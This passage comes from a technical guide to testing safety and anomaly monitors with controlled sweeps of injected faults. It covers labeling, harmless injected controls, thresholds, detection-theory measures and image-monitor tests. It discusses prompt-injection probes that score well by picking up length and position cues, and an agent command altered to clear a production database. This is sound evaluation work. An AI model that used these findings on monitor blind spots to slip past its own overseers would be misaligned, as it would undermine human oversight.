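The two faults that were hardest to detect were also excluded most often. The follow-up's main results use only the four faults that passed everywhere, on which the best detector had an average AUROC of 0.958. The same detector scored only about 0.68 on delayed readings in LunarLander and Breakout. Leaving out the 15 pairs was reasonable, because a sweep needs levels that the tester can control. But a robot can suffer from delayed readings even if a tester can't build five controlled levels of delay, so a coverage claim has to list the excluded pairs as untested.

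The tiers come from one pilot policy, and another policy may react differently to the same fault. Each tier is also relative to the maximum for its own pair, so the third tier of noise and the third tier of a stuck engine are not equally large. *EAST* avoids a common scale of low, medium and high for its eight types of fault for a similar reason.

### A fault that takes effect may do no harm

A fault can change the data as planned without creating the danger the tester intended. For each of its 1,600 faulty runs, *EAST* separately checks whether the change took effect, whether the robot then encountered the intended hazard, and whether it broke a safety rule. The robots did six tasks, such as handing over a block, under two control policies.

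The change took effect in all 1,600 runs, but the robot met the intended hazard in only 1,230 of them (77%). It broke a safety rule in 699 (44% of all runs) and got through the hazard without breaking one in 531. In the remaining 370, it failed the task in an ordinary way. The robot met the hazard in 51.5% of the runs where the fault changed a command to the gripper, and in all of the runs where the fault changed the timing of a handover.

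Random differences between runs don't explain these figures. Exact replays of all 1,600 runs with the same seeds reproduced their safety-relevant behaviour, and the dummy injections described earlier caused no false reports.

This affects the labels in a monitor test. Suppose a monitor should flag broken safety rules, but the tester labels all 1,600 faulty runs as failures. A perfect monitor would flag only the 699 that broke a rule, so it would appear to miss the other 901, or 56% of failures. The labeling error can also distort a sensitivity curve. If stronger faults lead to more broken rules, the curve rises with fault strength even if the monitor is equally good at every level.

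The tester should therefore label each run by what happened in it, and decide in advance whether the monitor has to flag the fault, the hazard or the broken rule. Task completion can't replace these labels. In one run, a fault changed the instruction to "place the plate on the container", and the robot put the container down in the wrong place but eventually completed the original task. If some runs at one level turn out to be harmless, deleting only those runs would leave different hosts at different levels, so it is safer to drop the affected hosts from every level and report how many were dropped.

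### Construction errors and how to test for them

| Error | Test |
|---|---|
| The edit leaves a trace that reveals the injection | Write a simple rule that knows only the construction method, and see whether it finds the injected cases |
| The injected version has a different length, position or style | Try to separate anomalies from clean cases using only these features |
| The label no longer holds | Check the outcome of every case, or ask experts to judge a sample without seeing the labels |
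| The attribute carries another one with it | Measure the other attributes at every level |

Zhao and colleagues found the first error in their own data. They represented each agent run as a graph that links every step to the earlier steps it depends on, and planted faults by redirecting or deleting a link. These edits broke a pattern that held in all clean graphs, so a rule that only checked for the pattern detected them perfectly. In a second version, they changed a value in the run itself and rebuilt the links from the edited record, which kept the pattern intact. They still don't treat results on either version as evidence, partly because people have not yet confirmed that the planted faults are real faults.

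Human reviewers can also look for traces. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) had experts review 24 software defects without knowing which were injected and which had occurred naturally, and reports no obvious signs of injection. This is a weaker test because a monitor may detect regularities that people miss. The study also tested its labels by checking whether the symptoms of the 65 injected problems led to the right diagnosis, which they did in 81.5% of cases.

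A classifier can score nearly perfectly using only length and position. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied monitors for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads. The monitors were probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The usual test takes its clean cases from other moments in the attacked conversations. On this test, a classifier given only seven numbers about position and length reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. When the clean cases were instead clean versions of the same moments, its AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. It stayed above chance (0.5) because an injection usually makes the text longer.

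The fourth error is easy to make when the attribute is size. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) planted small deviations in the movements of a surgical robot. A deviation of less than a millimetre could be detectable as a sudden step but go unnoticed when spread over a longer period. If a tester makes deviations larger by letting them build up for longer, size and duration change together, and the sweep can't separate their effects. The same error occurred in images when shorter hair also made faces look more masculine.

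### An injected but harmless control

To tell whether a monitor reacts to the danger or to the insertion itself, the tester needs a control that goes through the same insertion procedure but contains nothing dangerous. A clean twin can't separate the two because it lacks both the danger and the insertion.

Kale and Vishwanath made such controls by keeping the formatting of each attack and replacing the attacker's request with a harmless notice. They tested probes for six language models, in applications that appeared in the probes' training data. Probes trained in the usual way scored close to 1 on the usual test, but at the default threshold they flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the harmless look-alikes.

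Adding clean twins, look-alikes and some plain-text attacks to the training data, and using a slightly different classifier, cut these false alarms to 17% and 11%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the new probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In applications outside the training data, false alarms stayed low, but the share of attacks caught depended on the language model.

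The same idea works for a monitor of agent commands. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear the database "orders-test", and the tester creates an anomaly by changing the name in the agent's command to "orders-main". The harmless control uses the same altered command, but the tester also changes the user's request to "orders-main", so the user has asked for what the agent does. A monitor that flags both versions is probably reacting to the name rather than to the missing permission.

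The tester should run this control at every level of the sweep, because the edit may become more conspicuous as the danger increases. If, at some level, the monitor flags 90% of the anomalies, 60% of the harmless controls and 5% of the clean twins, most of its apparent success comes from detecting the edit.

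## Estimating detection rates from a sweep

At each level of the sweep, the monitor flags k of n injected cases, and k/n estimates its detection rate at that level. Before scoring any anomaly, the tester has to set one alarm threshold for all levels, using clean cases kept out of the rest of the test. A threshold tuned on the sweep would fit those particular cases and inflate the estimated detection rates.

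### Setting the threshold on clean cases

To get a false alarm rate of 1%, the tester scores a large set of clean cases and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves that with m independent clean cases, the true rate exceeds the target by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 5%, that is 4.3 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 1.4 points with 10,000. The bound holds for every possible distribution of scores, so the actual error is usually much smaller.

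The bound also assumes that the clean cases resemble the ones the monitor will see later, and this assumption often fails. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set its monitors' thresholds to flag 1% of 10,000 opening messages from one public chat collection. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of the messages in another collection. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold that flagged none of 192 clean calibration replies flagged 15 of 192 (8%) from one model and 69 of 192 (36%) from another once the request templates and source formats changed. Zero of 192 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.9%, so chance can't explain the higher rates.

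The tester should therefore report what fraction of the sweep's own clean twins the monitor flags, without adjusting the threshold. If the monitor flags 8% of them, the detection rates were measured at a false alarm rate of 8%, whatever the target was.

### Sensitivity and readiness to flag

A monitor can flag more anomalies because it has become better at recognising them, or because it has become readier to flag everything. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every case gives the monitor some amount of evidence, which varies from case to case along a bell curve. The curve for anomalies has the same width as the one for clean cases but lies further to the right, and the monitor flags whatever exceeds a cut-off. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity d′. The position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks is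 the criterion c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate (the detection rate), F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. A positive c means the monitor is biased against flagging.

Suppose a monitor flags 84% of anomalies and 16% of clean cases, which gives d′ = 2 and c = 0. The tester adds "flag only clear violations" to the monitor's prompt, and the rates fall to 69% and 7%. d′ is still 2, so the monitor distinguishes anomalies from clean cases as well as before, even though its detection rate is lower. Only c has changed, to 0.5. Lowering the alarm threshold would restore the lost detections, along with the false alarms.

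Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, measured the two quantities separately in 44 open language models that had to decide whether an action was warranted. On an existing test of when to call a tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, so they need opposite corrections.

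For their own test, they wrote 1,880 questions about physical situations and used rules to compute how much each action would help, on a scale from −3 to +3. For example, a humidifier scores +2 in a very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one. They then fitted a curve to each model's share of "yes" answers along this scale. They took the curve's slope as the model's sensitivity and the point where it crosses 50% as the model's criterion.

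They then tried to move the criterion alone. They added a fixed vector to a model's internal activations, which made it more likely to act, and trained the original model to imitate this altered copy. In Qwen3-8B, the crossing point moved from +2.33 to −2.11, and the slope rose from 0.47 to 0.55, a change within the margin of error. None of the four models trained this way showed a significant change in sensitivity, but for two of them the data were too imprecise to rule one out.

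Ordinary changes to a prompt can have a similar effect. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether German texts were written by an AI, and varied one sentence in the prompt to say that either 20% or 80% of the texts were. The higher figure moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whichever figure the prompt included. Sensitivity also changed, by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction, so the separation between criterion and sensitivity is only approximate.

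Earlier work in the same conversation can also affect how readily a model raises an alarm. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had models check correct mathematical solutions. When the context already contained a finished check and repair of a different solution, false alarms fell by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across all 15 combinations of model and wording. The criterion moved in every combination, and the change in d′ was never significant, although the test for d′ was only half as sensitive. A tester should therefore keep the monitor's prompt and context identical at every level of a sweep.

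The formula fails at rates of 0% and 100%, where z is infinite. Dong and colleagues use a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of cases. But with this correction, zero false alarms in 20 clean cases gives z(F) = −1.98 and zero in 200 gives −2.81, so d′ rises just because the tester ran more clean cases.

In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 language models engineering problems with loads or speeds at known distances from the point of physical failure. Rewording the rule for when to decline led Anthropic's Opus 5 to reject 10 of 20 impossible steel beams instead of 3. Because it wrongly rejected none of the 20 possible beams under either wording, these counts can't show whether its sensitivity or its criterion changed.

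If anomalies vary more than clean cases do, the assumption of equal widths also fails. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of d′ for unequal widths and points to AUC as a measure that needs no assumption about the shape of the curves.

### Fitting a sensitivity curve

If the levels have a natural order, a curve can summarise the whole sweep and estimate detection between the tested levels. A common choice is

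p(x) = g + (1 − g − l) / (1 + exp(−b(x − a)))

where

- p(x) is the probability that the monitor flags an anomaly at level x
- g is the floor, the share it flags even when the anomaly is too weak to matter, which should be close to the false alarm rate
- l is the lapse rate, the share it misses however strong the anomaly is
- a is the level halfway between the floor and the ceiling, which is 1 − l
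- b is the steepness, so a larger b means a sharper change from missing to detecting
- exp is the exponential function

In this invented example, the tester runs 100 cases at each of six levels. The fitted values are a = 3.6, b = 1.5, g = 0.02 and l = 0.04. The last column gives a separate exact 95% confidence interval for each count.

| Level | Flagged out of 100 | Fitted curve | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
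| 1 | 4 | 3.9% | 1.1–9.9% |
| 2 | 10 | 9.8% | 4.9–17.6% |
| 3 | 29 | 29.2% | 20.4–38.9% |
| 4 | 63 | 62.7% | 52.8–72.4% |
| 5 | 86 | 85.7% | 77.6–92.1% |
| 6 | 94 | 93.5% | 87.4–97.8% |

Software finds the four values by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve under which the observed flags and misses are most probable. To find the level where detection reaches 90%, set p(x) = 0.9 and solve for x:

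x = a + (1/b) ln[(0.9 − g) / (1 − l − 0.9)] = 3.6 + ln(0.88/0.06)/1.5 ≈ 5.4

On this curve, detection never exceeds 96%, however strong the anomalies are. The monitor may never receive the evidence it needs to catch the remaining 4%.

The counts are much better evidence for the 90% level than for the ceiling. A curve without lapses (l = 0, a = 3.66, b = 1.35) predicts 5, 11, 31, 62, 86 and 96 flags, and chance could easily explain the difference between these and the observed counts. This curve puts 90% detection at almost the same level, 5.3, but its detection rate rises towards 100%. To choose between the two curves, the tester could run 300 cases at level 8, where the curve with lapses predicts about 12 misses and the curve without them predicts about one.

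### When a curve is the wrong model

Colours, languages and types of tool have no order, so a curve through them has no meaning. The tester should report a separate rate and interval for each.

Even when the levels are ordered, detection sometimes falls as severity rises. Suppose a road monitor detects an object in 20%, 60%, 90%, 60% and 20% of cases as its size increases, with the rate falling because very large objects start to look like background. The best-fitting curve that never falls rises from 20% to a plateau at 57.5%, which hides both the peak and the drop after it. Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* that their detector may similarly mistake real cracks longer than 300 mm for background, yet the curve they fitted can only rise with length.

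A curve can also fit reasonably well and still mislead. The models that Dong and colleagues tested responded to whether an action helped but hardly at all to how much it helped, so a single-step function predicted their answers as well as the smooth curve did. In 9 of 21 models, the share of "yes" answers stayed below 50% at every level, so the reported 50% crossing point existed only on the fitted curve.

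The simplest way to check the fit is to plot the raw rates next to the curve. A formal check is the deviance, which compares the curve's likelihood with the likelihood of a model with a separate rate for each level. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) uses deviance to check curves fitted to data from both people and image classifiers. If the deviance is large, the tester should report the separate rates instead of the curve.

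### How much a count can prove

A perfect score on a few cases is only limited evidence of a high detection rate. Jaiswal, Hellum and Heiberg (2026), in *Smart Sensing for Safer Bridges*, injected anomalies into 11 days of strain measurements from three locations on a Norwegian bridge. They added 18 anomalies to each signal, with two copies of each combination of three types (single spikes, short events and lasting shifts) and three strengths. Isolation Forest detected all 18 in one signal, 13 in another and none in the third.

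An exact binomial interval contains every true detection rate that is reasonably compatible with the count. For 18 of 18, the lower end is the rate p at which a monitor would detect all 18 anomalies with a probability of 2.5%. Solving p<sup>18</sup> = 0.025 gives p ≈ 81.5%, so a monitor that misses almost one anomaly in five could still detect all 18. The interval for 13 of 18 runs from 46.5% to 90.3%, and for 0 of 18 from 0% to 18.5%.

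These intervals describe the particular mix of types and strengths that the team injected. Each type has only two cases at each strength, and detecting both gives a lower bound of 15.8% on the detection rate. The results don't show whether the 5 misses in the second signal were the weakest anomalies. The two signals are also hard to compare, because the team tuned the detector separately for each and set the expected share of anomalies a hundred times lower for the one with the perfect score. Jaiswal and colleagues caution that the injected anomalies may not represent real ones.

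To show with 95% confidence that a monitor detects at least 90% of a kind of anomaly, a tester needs 29 detections in 29 cases, or 36 in 36 for a two-sided interval. Near 50% detection, 100 cases give an interval from about 40% to 60%, and 400 cases narrow it to about 45% to 55%.

### Reused hosts and repeated runs

The binomial interval assumes that the cases are independent, which they aren't if the tester injects several anomalies into one host. A dark photograph, for example, may hide all five objects placed in it. Suppose a tester puts five anomalies into each of 20 hosts, and the outcomes within a host have a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, so the 100 cases give about as much information as 33 independent ones.

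The remedy is to resample hosts instead of cases. From 20 hosts, the computer draws 20 at random, allowing repeats, and includes every case built on each drawn host at every level. It then recalculates the detection rates or refits the curve. It repeats the whole process a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Laubrock resampled this way because 103 newspaper segments came from only 14 articles. Mazaheri and Mazaheri reused 50 earlier conversations across 465 test items and resampled the conversations, which widened the interval for their main result by a median of 14%.

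A random monitor, such as a language model, may flag a transcript on one run and pass it on the next, so Mazaheri and Mazaheri ran every item eight times. The tester can average the runs into one score per case, such as 6 flags out of 8, and then resample hosts as before. The extra runs make the estimate for that case more precise but give no information about other cases. The scores for individual cases are also worth keeping, because they show whether a monitor with a 50% detection rate flags every case half the time or always flags the same half. Running the monitor twice on each case would improve detection only in the first situation.

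A hosted model can also change from one day to the next. In one of Yang and Wang's experiments, Opus 5 rejected 3 of the 20 impossible beams. A day later, under the same rule for declining, it rejected none of the same 20. The difference may be chance, but it is a good reason to run all the levels of a sweep at the same time, or in random order.

### Searching many levels for the worst one

A tester who sweeps enough levels for weak spots will find some apparent ones by chance. If a monitor's true detection rate is 90% at each of 40 levels, and the tester runs 20 cases per level, there is an 83% chance that at least one level will have a measured rate of 75% or lower.

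The best remedy is to rerun the apparent weak spot with new hosts and report only the new count. If that's impractical, the tester can widen the intervals. If each of 40 intervals has 99.875% confidence, all 40 hold together with at least 95% confidence. Tests of differences need a correction too. When Yang and Wang told their models they would gain one point for a correct answer and lose nine for a wrong one, Opus 5's rejections of impossible disks rose from 9 of 18 to all 18. Even that increase was no longer significant after they corrected for all 40 comparisons.

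### The 90/95 rule in materials inspection

Engineers who look for cracks in aircraft parts and welds have long used curves of this kind, which they call probability-of-detection curves. The flaw size with an estimated 90% chance of detection is called a<sub>90</sub>. Because this estimate is uncertain, they usually report a<sub>90/95</sub>, the upper 95% confidence bound on it. According to *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019), a<sub>90/95</sub> is the standard measure of an inspection method. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) notes that the choice of 90% and 95% is arbitrary. Testers of safety monitors can therefore pick other figures, preferably before seeing the results.

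In the invented sweep, a<sub>90</sub> is level 5.4. With g and l fixed at their fitted values, its upper 95% bound is roughly level 5.7. Uncertainty about l raises that bound, because a curve with l of 0.10 or more never reaches 90%.

Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, show how much flaws can differ in how easily they are detected. They simulated X-ray images of welds with 105 cracks, and five inspectors examined each crack twice. Because the resulting 1,050 answers come from only 105 cracks, treating the answers as independent would make the intervals too narrow. The paper's model therefore separates the sources of variation. The depth at which an inspector just detects a crack had a median of 33 micrometres, with a standard deviation of 15 between cracks, 4 between inspectors, and 2 between repeated looks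 at the same crack.

These estimates imply that the chance of detection climbs from 50% to 90% within about 3 micrometres of extra depth for a particular crack shape and inspector, but over about 20 micrometres for a randomly chosen crack and inspector. Likewise, a monitor that is quite consistent on each host can have a shallow sensitivity curve if the hosts differ a lot in difficulty.

Kompanets and colleagues applied the method to an AI detector, using 239 photographs in which inspectors' marks showed the length of the crack. Their fitted curve reaches 90% detection at about 117 mm. The accepted industry curve for human visual inspection reaches that level at 372 mm, and a curve from an earlier trial with human inspectors reaches it at 139 mm. However, the AI detector's threshold was so low that it raised false alarms in 20% of images. Beyond about 150 mm, the curve from the human trial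 is also higher than the detector's, although that trial included no cracks that long.

Kompanets and colleagues also wanted a separate curve for each range of image resolution. A guideline calls for at least 60 samples per curve, so they added two shrunken copies of every photograph. This is a reasonable way to vary resolution, but several copies of one crack can end up in the same range and count as separate samples towards the 60.

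For safety, the largest flaw inspectors might miss matters more than the smallest flaw they can detect. *A Statistical Framework for Improved Automatic Flaw Detection in Nondestructive Evaluation Images* (2017) quotes a saying among inspectors to this effect.

### Choosing the levels

A sweep should start with a fixed grid that runs from anomalies nobody could detect to ones that any monitor should catch. Xia and colleagues concentrated their cracks around the expected limit of detection but included obvious and invisible ones as well. If the grid is too narrow, the threshold may lie outside it. Three of the models that Yang and Wang tested rejected nearly every impossible design, even at 0.01% beyond the physical limit, the smallest distance in the experiment. The result therefore shows only that their thresholds are no higher than 0.01%.

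After the grid, adaptive testing puts new cases where they are most informative. The simplest version makes the next anomaly weaker after a detection and stronger after a miss, which keeps the test near the level where half the anomalies are detected. A more flexible version refits the curve after each batch and picks the level that should reduce the uncertainty most. *ALINE* (2025) trains a neural network to make such choices, and its test problems include a four-parameter curve like the one above. In the invented sweep, a tester interested in 90% detection would add cases between levels 5 and 6, because more cases at level 1 would hardly change the estimate. The tester should draw the hosts for each new batch at random from one pool, because otherwise the later levels could have easier hosts.

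Adaptive testing relies on the assumed curve being correct and uses few cases far from the threshold. It can therefore miss a drop in detection at high severity, and it provides little information about the lapse rate. On a dense grid of beam loads, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 accepted all six designs at 0.03% beyond collapse and rejected all six at 0.1%. An adaptive test would probably have settled between those two levels and indicated a sharp threshold. Yet in Yang and Wang's main set of beams, where the violations were larger, the same model missed 5 of 20.

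The tester should therefore reserve some cases for levels far from the threshold, regardless of the early results. In the invented example, that could mean 600 cases on the grid, 200 between levels 5 and 6, and 300 at level 8. A few misses at level 8 would show that the monitor sometimes misses even very strong anomalies.

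## Sweeps for image monitors

The easiest way to make levels for an image sweep is to apply a filter, such as blur or added noise, at several strengths. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known set of this kind, ImageNet-C. It contains photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes of objects, altered by 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and pixelation. Each type has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 altered versions.

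ImageNet-C tests classifiers, and its main score combines the errors from all five severity levels. A classifier that gets gradually worse can therefore score the same as one that suddenly fails at level 4, so anyone testing monitors should report each level separately. The corrupted images also differ from the originals slightly more than intended, because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved them as lightly compressed JPEGs. A photograph with added noise, for example, also has compression artefacts. In a monitor test, the clean copy of each image should go through the same compression.

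These corruptions are also no longer new to models. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that models now train on huge collections of web images, which already contain blur and compression artefacts, so it offers six new distortions instead.

Current work also uses image generators, which can produce changes that are hard to make with a filter, such as covering an object with snow. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) trained adjustable sliders for 14 changes of weather and style. Each slider acts only in the later steps of generation, so the object mostly keeps its shape as the change gets stronger. They tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking changed with both the type of change and its strength.

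The clean twin of a generated snowy image should also be generated, because a real photograph would differ in more than the snow. Even without snow, ResNet-50, a standard classifier, recognised only 68% of the generator's images, and 74% after Dünkel and colleagues tuned the generator to imitate ImageNet. A strong setting can destroy the object, so images also need to be checked for this. The usual automatic check wrongly discarded 36% of the usable images, including many difficult ones, which made the classifier look more robust than it was. The team's better check wrongly discarded 12%.

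### What else changes with each attribute

| Axis | Common way to vary it | What else tends to change |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Rescale a pasted object | Visible detail, sharpness of the edges |
| Distance | Render the scene with the object further away | Size and height in the image |
| Contrast | Filter the object or the whole image | Brightness, colour |
| Blur | Filter the object or the whole image | Contrast of fine details |
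| Texture | Repaint the object in a renderer or an AI image editor | Brightness, sometimes shape |
| Position | Move the object within the photograph | Background, correct size and lighting |
| Semantic novelty (how unlike the known classes the object is) | Replace the object | Almost everything |

A tester who pastes an anomaly into an image can set its size directly. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), the anomalies in the public test set RoadAnomaly21 cover between 0.5% and 40% of the image, but these are different objects in different scenes, so they don't form a sweep. A generative model can also paint the anomaly into the image, and the method in *Few-Shot Anomaly-Driven Generation for Anomaly Classification and Segmentation* (2025) uses a box to set the anomaly's position and size. But if the model paints a new anomaly for each box, the shape may change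 along with the size.

An object pasted from an unrelated photograph often has an unusual texture for the scene. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, argue that detectors trained on such images learn to look for unusual textures and overlook familiar objects in dangerous places, such as a traffic cone in the driving lane. They instead took objects that already appear in street photographs and put them on the road. People then removed images with floating objects or wrong perspective. The team used the remaining 6,000 or so images for training, but the same edit would also work for testing position if the clean twin showed the cone at the roadside. The tester would have to rescale the cone to fit each position, so its size in the image may change too.

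### Distance in a simulator and on the road

Distance is easiest to control in a simulator. Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception*, used the driving simulator CARLA to repeat the same scenes with an object 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres away. They asked small models that read images and text simple questions, such as whether a pedestrian was present, and included scenes without one. The best model answered about 60% of all questions correctly, compared with about 85% for a small group of people.

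For pedestrians, the simulator provided 180 images at every distance, while the matching set of real photographs has 31 at 5 metres and 660 at 30 metres. The simulator could not keep the background the same for traffic lights, however, because they are fixed in place and the team had to move the car instead. At 5 metres, the lights were outside the camera's view.

Distance also changes the size of the object in the image. At 50 metres, an object appears a fifth as tall as at 10 metres and covers a twenty-fifth of the area. To find out whether this smaller size explains a drop in detection, a tester can leave the object at 10 metres and shrink it to a fifth of its height and width. If the monitor misses the shrunken object as often as it misses the full-sized one at 50 metres, the loss of pixels is probably enough to explain the drop.

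For *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) recorded objects such as buckets, chairs and ladders on real roads with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. They report average precision, which is high when a monitor ranks anomalous points above normal ones. The best of their five monitors reached 8.49% for points 10 to 20 metres away, 0.38% at 30 to 40 metres and 0.03% at 40 to 50 metres. It also did better on large objects (14.35%) than on medium (4.30%) or small ones (2.50%).

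These figures come from sorting recorded cases into groups whose objects and streets also differ, so they don't isolate the effect of distance or size. An object's "size" here is its largest number of laser points divided by its height, so this measure depends partly on how close the car came. Distant objects also return fewer points, and average precision falls when anomalous points are rarer, even if the monitor separates them from normal points equally well.

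The evaluation also leaves out objects with fewer than five points and everything beyond 50 metres, although the labels extend to 150 metres. Whatever the cause, the monitors are close to useless at 40 to 50 metres.

### A contrast sweep from start to finish

*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) adapted a classic test of human vision to models that read both images and text. The aim was to find how faint a pattern can be before a model can no longer detect it, and how this limit depends on the fineness of the pattern.

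They made the patterns from random noise, filtered to a chosen fineness, and kept the average brightness constant. For each fineness, they used 160 evenly spaced contrasts from 0 (a blank image) to 0.8. They asked each model whether the image contained a pattern, using 25 wordings of the question, and showed it ten noise images for each combination of fineness, contrast and wording. Each model therefore gave 40,000 yes-or-no answers per fineness.

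They then fitted a curve for each fineness and wording:

P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)<sup>β</sup>)

P(c) is the probability of a "yes" at contrast c, α sets the position of the curve and β sets its steepness. The threshold is the contrast at which P(c) is 50%, or α(ln 2)<sup>1/β</sup>, and sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold. For example, if α = 0.10 and β = 2, the threshold is about 0.083 and the sensitivity is about 12.

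People see patterns of medium fineness best. Some of the eight open models had a similar peak, while others had flat or irregular curves. The correlation with the human curve was 0.86 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B but only 0.31 for the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B. No model matched both the shape and the height of the human curve.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B was fairly consistent, but the InternVL2.5 models often changed their answer to the same kind of image. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because the wordings don't all mean the same thing. One question was whether there is "a design" and another was whether there is "a noise", and a patch of random noise arguably contains only the second.

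The effect of wording is harder to interpret because the fitted curve has no floor to account for false alarms. If a wording makes the model more likely to say "yes" to every image, the fitted threshold falls and the model appears to detect anomalies better. Reporting the false alarm rate on blank images for each wording would show whether this happened.

The test also can't measure a sensitivity much above 200, because the faintest pattern had a contrast of about 0.005. More contrast levels near zero would have helped.

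Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also tested whether the curves predicted how accurately models classify photographs. They removed detail at one scale at a time, keeping the total change in pixel values the same. In the two InternVL3 models they examined, accuracy fell most when they removed detail at the scale to which the model was most sensitive. This is encouraging, but both models belong to one family, and noise patterns lack much of the structure of natural images.

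### Why one transformation is not enough

A monitor that detects one kind of altered image may fail completely on another. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of the same name for tuning and comparing monitors of neural networks. The researchers used it to test 19 monitors on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The table gives the AUROC of four of these monitors.

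| Change to the digits | GradNorm | MDS | MaxLogit | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Increased contrast | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Inverted colours | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Rotation | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.62 |

GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, was the best of the 19 monitors on noise and rotation. On inverted digits its AUROC was 0, meaning it scored almost every inverted digit as more normal than the ordinary ones. MDS, which measures how far an image's internal features are from those of normal images, detected the inverted digits perfectly. These rankings apply to one simple network, and the scores don't show how detection changes with the strength of each transformation. MDS scores can also vary with the type of processor.

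Very simple images can also reveal serious weaknesses. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) released 17 "unit tests" together with NINCO, a set of photographs without any ImageNet objects. Each test has 400 synthetic images of one kind, such as all black or all white. The researchers set the alarm threshold to flag 5% of normal images and suggest that a monitor fails a test if it misses more than 10% of the test's images.

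The monitor ViM and two related methods did well on natural photographs, yet each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. On one network, ViM missed only 0.5% of the images in a general test of single colours, but it missed every black, white and grey image. A broken camera or a covered lens could produce such images, so a sweep of brightness or colour should include the ends of the scale. It needs only a few copies of each, because images like the 400 black ones, which differ only in size and file format, provide much less evidence than 400 independent cases.

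The photographs in NINCO test monitors on semantic novelty. One of the best monitors missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which resemble the sea lions in ImageNet, and 84% of donuts, which resemble bagels. Ordering the new objects by their similarity to known ones would not turn these rates into a meaningful curve, because a donut and a seal differ in almost every other way too.

The labels on this axis can also be wrong. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected random samples from older test sets and found that, in one sample, 59.5% of the supposedly unfamiliar images contained an ImageNet object. A monitor that correctly recognised these objects would have received a lower score.

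### Searching for the worst image

In all of these tests, the tester chooses the images in advance. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a program to search for the anomaly that a monitor classifies as normal with the highest confidence. The paper calls this method Evaluation via Generation.

The normal images were small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the anomalies were photographs of house numbers. In one version, the search could rotate, shift, resize and skew a house number. In another, it could change the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. In a third, it could produce new house numbers with an image generator. The search moved through the settings at random, but favoured those that lowered the monitor's anomaly score. It sometimes accepted a setting that raised the score, so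 that it wouldn't get stuck near the first weak spot it found.

Before the search, several monitors looked equally good. CSI had an AUC of 0.998 on the original house numbers, and MD had 0.993. On the worst generated images that the search found, CSI still had 0.893, but MD had only 0.169. On the worst colour changes, CSI had 0.992 and MD had 0.484.

A search can find small blind spots that an even sweep would miss. Suppose a monitor misses an object only when each of four colour settings falls within a particular tenth of its range. This region is a ten-thousandth of all possible combinations, so random sampling would need 10,000 images on average to hit it once. A one-at-a-time sweep would never reach it unless the baseline was already in the right range on at least three settings. A search that follows the monitor's score could find the region much faster if the score starts to fall as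 the settings approach it.

A search doesn't measure how often the monitor fails. An AUC of 0.169 describes images that the program selected because the monitor did badly on them, and the detection rate on ordinary variations could still be high. The worst image may also differ from the original in several ways. The tester can find out which of them matters by returning one setting at a time to its baseline and checking when the monitor detects the object again. An even sweep is better for estimating the detection rate at each level, and a search is a useful addition when a single miss would be unacceptable.

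### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

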